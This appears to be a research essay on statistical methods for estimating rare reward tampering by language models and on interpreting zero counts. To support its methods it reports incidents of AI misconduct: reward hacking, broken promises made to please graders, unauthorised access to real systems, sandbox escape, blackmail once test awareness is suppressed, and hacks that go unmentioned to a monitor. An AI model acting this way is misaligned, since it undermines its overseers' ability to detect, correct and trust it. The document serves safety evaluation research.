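In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their proposals by steering the target model. They calculated the average difference in its internal activity between harmful and harmless examples, and added that difference to its activity as it wrote. To keep the importance weights stable, they blended the steered model's predictions with the target's, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting on 313 harmful requests, tested on five small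 open models, and on smaller tests of flattery and false claims. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also found that one Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than a Qwen model, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. The ranking of two arms could likewise depend on how many times researchers repeat each honeypot, if they count the honeypots that ever produce tampering instead of averaging the rates. Rewording also had very large effects. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording of a honeypot may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for other wordings, so a comparison should include many.

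Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events. They trained the proposal by adjusting a copy of the target model until the event became common, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because researchers can check the true probability of that independently. For those with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the compute used for training.

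Despite that efficiency, the estimates are not yet precise enough for a comparison. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within about a factor of 16 of the truth, on average. More samples would narrow this range if the proposal covers every important route to the event. Training the proposal also requires a quantity to increase, such as the probability of commands that write to the grader. If that quantity left out the score log, the proposal could sample tampering with the log far too rarely.

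In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs without a trained proposal. They repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. They then correct for that preference. They used this method to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, they could measure densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. They think their estimates for the most extreme texts are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

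Their method needs a score that changes gradually, such as readability. Tampering is a yes-or-no event, so researchers would have to invent a measure of how close a run came to it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Longer runs

All of this work used short texts. Yang and colleagues' outputs had at most 50 tokens and Dorman and colleagues' had 100, while an agentic run can have tens of thousands. An output's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small mismatches between the proposal and the target compound. If the proposal gives every token a probability just 1% higher than the target does, the weight is 0.37 after 100 tokens and about 0.00005 after 1,000. In practice the mismatch varies from run to run, and a few runs with very large weights can determine the estimate.

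Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends their method to several turns but have not tested it. When a model uses tools, the tools' outputs would cancel out of the weights, because they are equally likely after the same commands whichever model issued them. The model's own reasoning and commands would remain, and they are long enough to cause the problem.

Splitting divides the path to a rare event into stages and restarts from the runs that reach each stage, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs open the grader. Researchers save the state of each run at that point and continue it 20 times, and 20 of these 1,000 continuations tamper. The estimated tampering rate is 5% × 2% = 0.1%, based on 20 cases, whereas 1,000 complete runs would have produced about one. The 20 cases come from at most 50 saved states, so they contain less information than 20 independent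 cases. Researchers would also have to count any tampering that did not begin with opening the grader.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a form of splitting to language models. The method works on the models' internal activity, because text is made of discrete tokens and is hard to change gradually. Restarting an agent from saved states is simpler and would work on both arms if each arm's continuations started from its own runs. Otherwise, a safety-trained model continuing the comparison arm's work would be in situations it might never have reached itself.

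### Reweighting the scenarios

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reweight the questions but not the answers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problem templates by changing names and numbers. Three models' errors clustered on particular versions. On one template, for instance, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

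The method draws a sample of versions, finds the ones the model gets wrong, and shifts the next sample towards the names and numbers in those versions. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall error rate by importance sampling, weighting each version by its original chance of being drawn divided by its chance after the shifts. In the best case this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but most savings were less than tenfold.

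They also compared models with failure rates similar to those expected for tampering. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.0614%. Direct counting would need about 53,000 runs of each model to detect this difference with 80% power, according to the two-proportion formula. Reweighting reduced the runs needed for a given precision by a factor of about 4 for gpt-oss-20b and 16 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

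The same approach could work for tampering, because researchers choose the scenarios and so know the weights exactly, however long the runs are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model tampers in 5% of runs on two of 100 scenarios and never on the rest. If half of 1,000 runs go to those two scenarios, about 25 runs will involve tampering. Each of these has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.1%. With honeypots built from interchangeable parts, like those of Souly and colleagues, researchers could use the search to find which combinations of parts lead to tampering.

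However, Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the most common of several answers (16 in this comparison) was wrong. This removes occasional errors, and rare tampering is usually occasional. A model that tampers in 5% of runs on a scenario will almost never tamper in most of 16 runs. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings without the vote. The search also needs some failures to learn from, and in the example above, 1,000 evenly spread runs would contain only one on average.

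For a fair comparison, the search should use runs from both arms. If it used only the comparison arm, it would concentrate on the scenarios where that arm tampers and could miss scenarios where only the safety-trained arm tampers. Kim and colleagues always draw 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. That keeps the weights from becoming extreme, but a scenario the search missed would still get few runs.

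### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking, which is much more common than tampering and may lead to it. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they use invented documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, then compare what the copies do.

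The documents need a second authority who disagrees with the grader. When the researchers described only one authority, models inferred that the others would agree with it, so a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please its users. If the two authorities disagree, the model has to side with one of them.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can finish its coding only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, while the other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task.

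| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs. The gaps between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before fine-tuning. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

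On coding style, the gap also grew over training when the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed little when the grader was not involved, as when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular. But this was a single training run, and the increase was much clearer on some coding tests than on others.

Choosing a coding style or breaking a promise to satisfy the grader is not tampering, because neither changes the grader or the score record. A strongly reward-seeking model might never tamper, for instance if it believes the grader penalises edits to the tests.

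Running the method on both arms would take four fine-tuned copies, two for each arm. Suppose that the comparison arm's copies follow a preference in 80% and 20% of runs, and the safety-trained arm's copies in 60% and 30%. The gaps in log-odds are 2.8 and 1.3. With 300 runs of each copy, the difference between these gaps, 1.5, has a standard error of about 0.27, so 1,200 runs in total would be enough to detect it. That standard error covers only the sampling of runs, and repeating the fine-tuning and the safety training would add variation.

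Measuring both coding style and honesty would be best. Harmlessness training often rewards honesty directly, so the safety-trained model might keep its promises whatever it believes about the grader. If the gap shrank for honesty but not for coding style, the training would have protected honesty without making the model's behavior depend less on its grader in general.

Fine-tuning the beliefs into the model also reduces one problem with evaluation awareness. When a prompt stated what the grader wanted, some models treated the statement as a trap and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues argue that faults in the documents, such as one authority being more believable than the other, can't explain a change between two versions of a model. That holds for two arms only if both absorb the documents equally well. Researchers should check this by questioning each copy about the documents and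 seeing whether it recalls them while it works. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was sometimes poor on complex tasks, and they had to revise the documents and fine-tuning many times to get reliable results. If neither arm shows a gap, the documents may have failed. A model already known to game its graders, such as Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, would serve as a positive control.

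## What a low or zero rate shows

The safety-trained arm may show no tampering, whichever method researchers choose. A count of zero is consistent with many true rates, so it supports some claims about a model much better than others.

### The limit after zero cases

Suppose a model tampers with probability *p* in each of *n* independent opportunities. The chance that it tampers in none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

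(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30 and advise surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

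| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | Practically zero |

If a model shows no tampering in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A model that tampers in 0.1% of runs on average would show no tampering in such a test more than a third of the time.

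These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error rate at its upper end, which raises the limit after 1,000 clean runs to 0.37%. Researchers should therefore state which kind they report.

A limit of 0.3% also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that probability depends on a prior belief about the rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% is considered equally likely beforehand, the true rate does have about a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard prior meant to express ignorance, the 95% limit is 0.19%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to such priors partly because they can give conflicting results, and recommends using whatever is already known about the event. For tampering, that could include the rates of earlier models on the same test.

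The same paper warns that deliberately cautious limits can distort later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point about combining risks. Suppose a model has 1,000 clean runs on each of five kinds of honeypot. The limit for each kind is 0.3%, so averaging the five limits also gives 0.3%, but pooling all 5,000 clean runs gives a limit of 0.06% on the model's average rate. Researchers should pool the runs before calculating the limit.

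The calculation also assumes that every run was an opportunity and that the grader catches all tampering. If only 700 of 1,000 runs were opportunities, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.43%. If the grader also misses a tenth of tampering cases, it rises to about 0.48%.

### How much a null result should change a belief

A developer may also want to know how far a clean result should shift an existing belief. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another. Suppose the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. For 520 clean runs, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, the ratio is

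(0.999 / 0.9995)<sup>520</sup> = 0.77.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 runs without tampering.

Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call such tests worthless. A clean result is strong evidence when the behaviour would otherwise have been common. The table compares a higher rate with half that rate, and values below 1 favour the lower rate.

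| Rates compared | Ratio after 520 clean runs | Ratio after one case in 520 runs | Clean runs for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 918 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

In the first row, even finding one case favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five cases. In the last row, finding no cases provides almost no evidence, and finding one nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

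The ratio depends on the alternative hypothesis. When a tampering rate of 0.1% is compared with no tampering, 1,000 clean runs give a ratio of 0.37, and a tenfold shift takes about 2,300 clean runs. Researchers should therefore name both hypotheses before they run the test.

The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a developer thinks the two rates equally likely and considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, the developer needs a hundredfold shift before release, which takes 915 clean runs if the higher rate is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. For very rare behaviour, no feasible number of runs is enough. Even 100,000 clean runs would not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%.

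### Sharper tests

Redesigning a test so that tampering is more frequent is often better than adding runs. Suppose researchers change a honeypot so that the model always comes across the grader, and this raises the two rates they want to distinguish from 0.1% and 0.05% to 10% and 5%. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate then takes 43 runs without tampering instead of 4,602.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the gap between the rates at which unsafe and acceptable models misbehave, not on how often the test provokes misconduct. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a red-team campaign, in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. In the comparison of 0.1% with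 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case.

Researchers need a positive control, a model known to tamper, to find out how often a test catches tampering. Anthropic used one in its simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The task had no honest solution. None of eight production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in a way designed to encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. A model that attacked at the same rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing seven runs in a row without an attack.

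The control provides less evidence about weaker tendencies. The error bar on its 38% rate ran from roughly 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, a rate of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%. If a production model recognises tests better than the control does, the control's result also overstates the test's sensitivity for that model.

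### Five claims

A low or zero rate can support at least five claims about reward tampering, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The model rarely tampers in these tests | Counts of opportunities and confirmed cases, with an upper limit |
| 2. It rarely tampers in similar tests it hasn't seen | Many scenarios, sampled from the group the claim covers and kept out of training |
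| 3. It rarely tampers in deployment | Evidence linking the tests to real use, including how often opportunities arise there |
| 4. Harmlessness training caused the low rate | A comparison arm that tampers often enough to show a reduction, a placebo and repeated training |
| 5. The model has no disposition to tamper | Evidence that no realistic circumstances would lead it to tamper |

The claims are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to establish, but the fifth does not imply the fourth, because a model could lack any disposition to tamper without harmlessness training.

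Even a claim limited to the tests that were run needs the counts behind the percentage. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the AI security company Gray Swan measured a reward hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model it tested. If each scenario had ten runs, 0.8% would be two cases in 250, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.9%. The rate also covers reward hacking in general, so the tampering rate could be much lower.

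**Similar unseen tests.** The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs for the second claim. If 2% of scenarios account for all the tampering, as in the earlier example, a set of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, however often researchers run it. Counting each scenario as one trial therefore gives a more realistic limit. If 100 scenarios show no tampering, up to about 3% of all similar scenarios could still produce it.

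A zero rate on one test may not carry over to a related test either. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, during ordinary coding tasks. But it took a severely harmful action in 33% of 150 runs of a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Both tests gave the model a reason to cross a boundary to finish its task. In the hacking exercise, however, an automated auditor was trying to elicit misconduct, so the 33% may be higher than a fixed scenario would produce.

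**Deployment.** Kaur points out that a clean test places no upper limit on the deployment rate without some assumption linking test situations to real ones. The model might misbehave only in a situation that is common in real use but almost absent from the test. One possible assumption is that no situation is more than, say, 20 times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment rate can then be at most 20 times the test rate, so an upper limit of 0.1% on the test rate becomes 2% for deployment. Even this weak limit fails if some real situations never occur in the test.

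Researchers also need to know how often agents have an opportunity to cheat in real work. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions of its hacking exercise, such as an impossible task, arise in deployment. If they are common, even a low rate of cheating can matter. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of opportunities and has 50 opportunities a day will cheat about once every two and a half days.

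**No disposition.** The fifth claim is the hardest to establish because a model can have a disposition that the test never triggers. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Qi and colleagues' gaming-trained model refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot, but could be led to help once a prompt stated that it would be graded and its environment contained a visible grader. Runs without a grader would have missed this, no matter how many there were.

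A model's awareness that it is being tested can also hide a disposition. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported in July 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in one of Anthropic's honeypots, but sometimes did once researchers suppressed its internal signals for "fake" and "fictional". If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running that test another 10,000 times mostly repeats the same observation. Varying the test conditions and measuring the model's internal activity both help, but neither can cover every circumstance. One confirmed case of tampering for the sake of the score would refute the fifth claim.

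### When neither arm tampers

If neither arm tampers, the experiment says almost nothing about the fourth claim. Let *b* and *s* again be the true rates in the comparison and safety-trained arms. With *n* runs in each, the chance of two clean results is

(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> × (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*n*(*b* + *s*)</sup>.

For rare tampering, this depends on the sum of the two rates, not on how that sum is split between them. The table shows three very different training effects, each with 1,000 runs per arm.

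| Effect of harmlessness training | Comparison arm | Safety-trained arm | Chance of zero in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves tampering | 0.1% | 0.05% | 22% |
| Changes nothing | 0.075% | 0.075% | 22% |
| Doubles tampering | 0.05% | 0.1% | 22% |

Finding no tampering in either arm therefore doesn't show whether training reduces tampering, has no effect on it or increases it. After 1,000 runs without tampering, the comparison arm's rate is probably below 0.3%, so training probably prevented at most about three cases per thousand opportunities in this test, though that could still be nine-tenths of the tampering or none of it.

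A zero rate is much more informative if the comparison arm does tamper. Suppose the comparison arm tampers in 20 of 1,000 opportunities and the safety-trained arm in none. Each of the 20 cases could have come from either arm, so the zero-event formula applies again, with *n* = 20. The safety-trained arm's share of all tampering is at most 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>, or 13.9%. Its rate is therefore at most 16% of the comparison arm's, a reduction of at least 84%. With six cases against none, the lower bound on the reduction is only 35%. Attributing the reduction to the training method still requires the placebo and repeated training runs.

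Researchers should not compare one arm's upper limit with the other's measured rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three can lead to this mistake, because it covers only the arm with no events. If the safety-trained arm tampers in none of 1,000 runs and the comparison arm tampers in one, the safety-trained arm has an upper limit of 0.3% and the comparison arm has a measured rate of 0.1%. Comparing these figures makes the safety-trained arm look three times worse, even though it tampered less.

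### Incidents that a search missed

Two cases from practice show how a low count can result from the way researchers look for misconduct. Neither measures tampering under harmlessness training.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it.

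A larger sample of the same kind would not have fixed this. Finding nothing more in 141,000 transcripts limits the rate of further incidents to about 1 in 47,000 only if the search did not overlook any relevant transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but a limited one with only four. If they are typical, finding all of them shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents (0.05<sup>1/4</sup>).

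The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. Anthropic deliberately included many transcripts that probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, so this figure isn't a rate of misconduct.

### Shortcuts that stopped appearing in the reasoning

The second case is a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

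Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

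Hacking probably increased, even though hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who counted only those terms. If hacking rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. That is a fall of about 10%, so the 61% figure probably exaggerates even the decline in open hacking.

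Harmlessness training could have a similar effect if it rewards reasoning that sounds decent. The safety-trained arm might then tamper as often as the comparison arm but discuss it less, so a grader that reads the reasoning would find fewer cases. Comparing the score record and the grader with sealed copies avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that can see the model's actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true.

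Training against a monitor can have the same result as the penalty in Google's run, because the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the misconduct. Google avoids using its monitors' outputs as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A report of a low tampering rate should therefore state whether the monitor that counted the cases was also used in training.

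### Reporting a null result

Developers' reports often omit what readers need to interpret a zero. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with information about how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur's reporting template includes both, along with the unit that counts as a trial, the upper limit, the likelihood ratio and the test's success rate on a positive control.

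For a tampering experiment with no cases in either arm, a suitable sentence would be:

The safety-trained model never altered its grader or score record in 3,000 scenarios drawn independently from a held-out pool, with one opportunity to tamper in each (one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.10% on the tampering rate). The comparison model didn't either, so we can't tell whether the safety training reduced tampering. The test did detect tampering in 60 of 200 runs of a model trained to tamper.

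This supports the first claim and, for scenarios from the same pool, the second. The shorter statement "The model did not tamper with its reward" could be read as any of the five claims.
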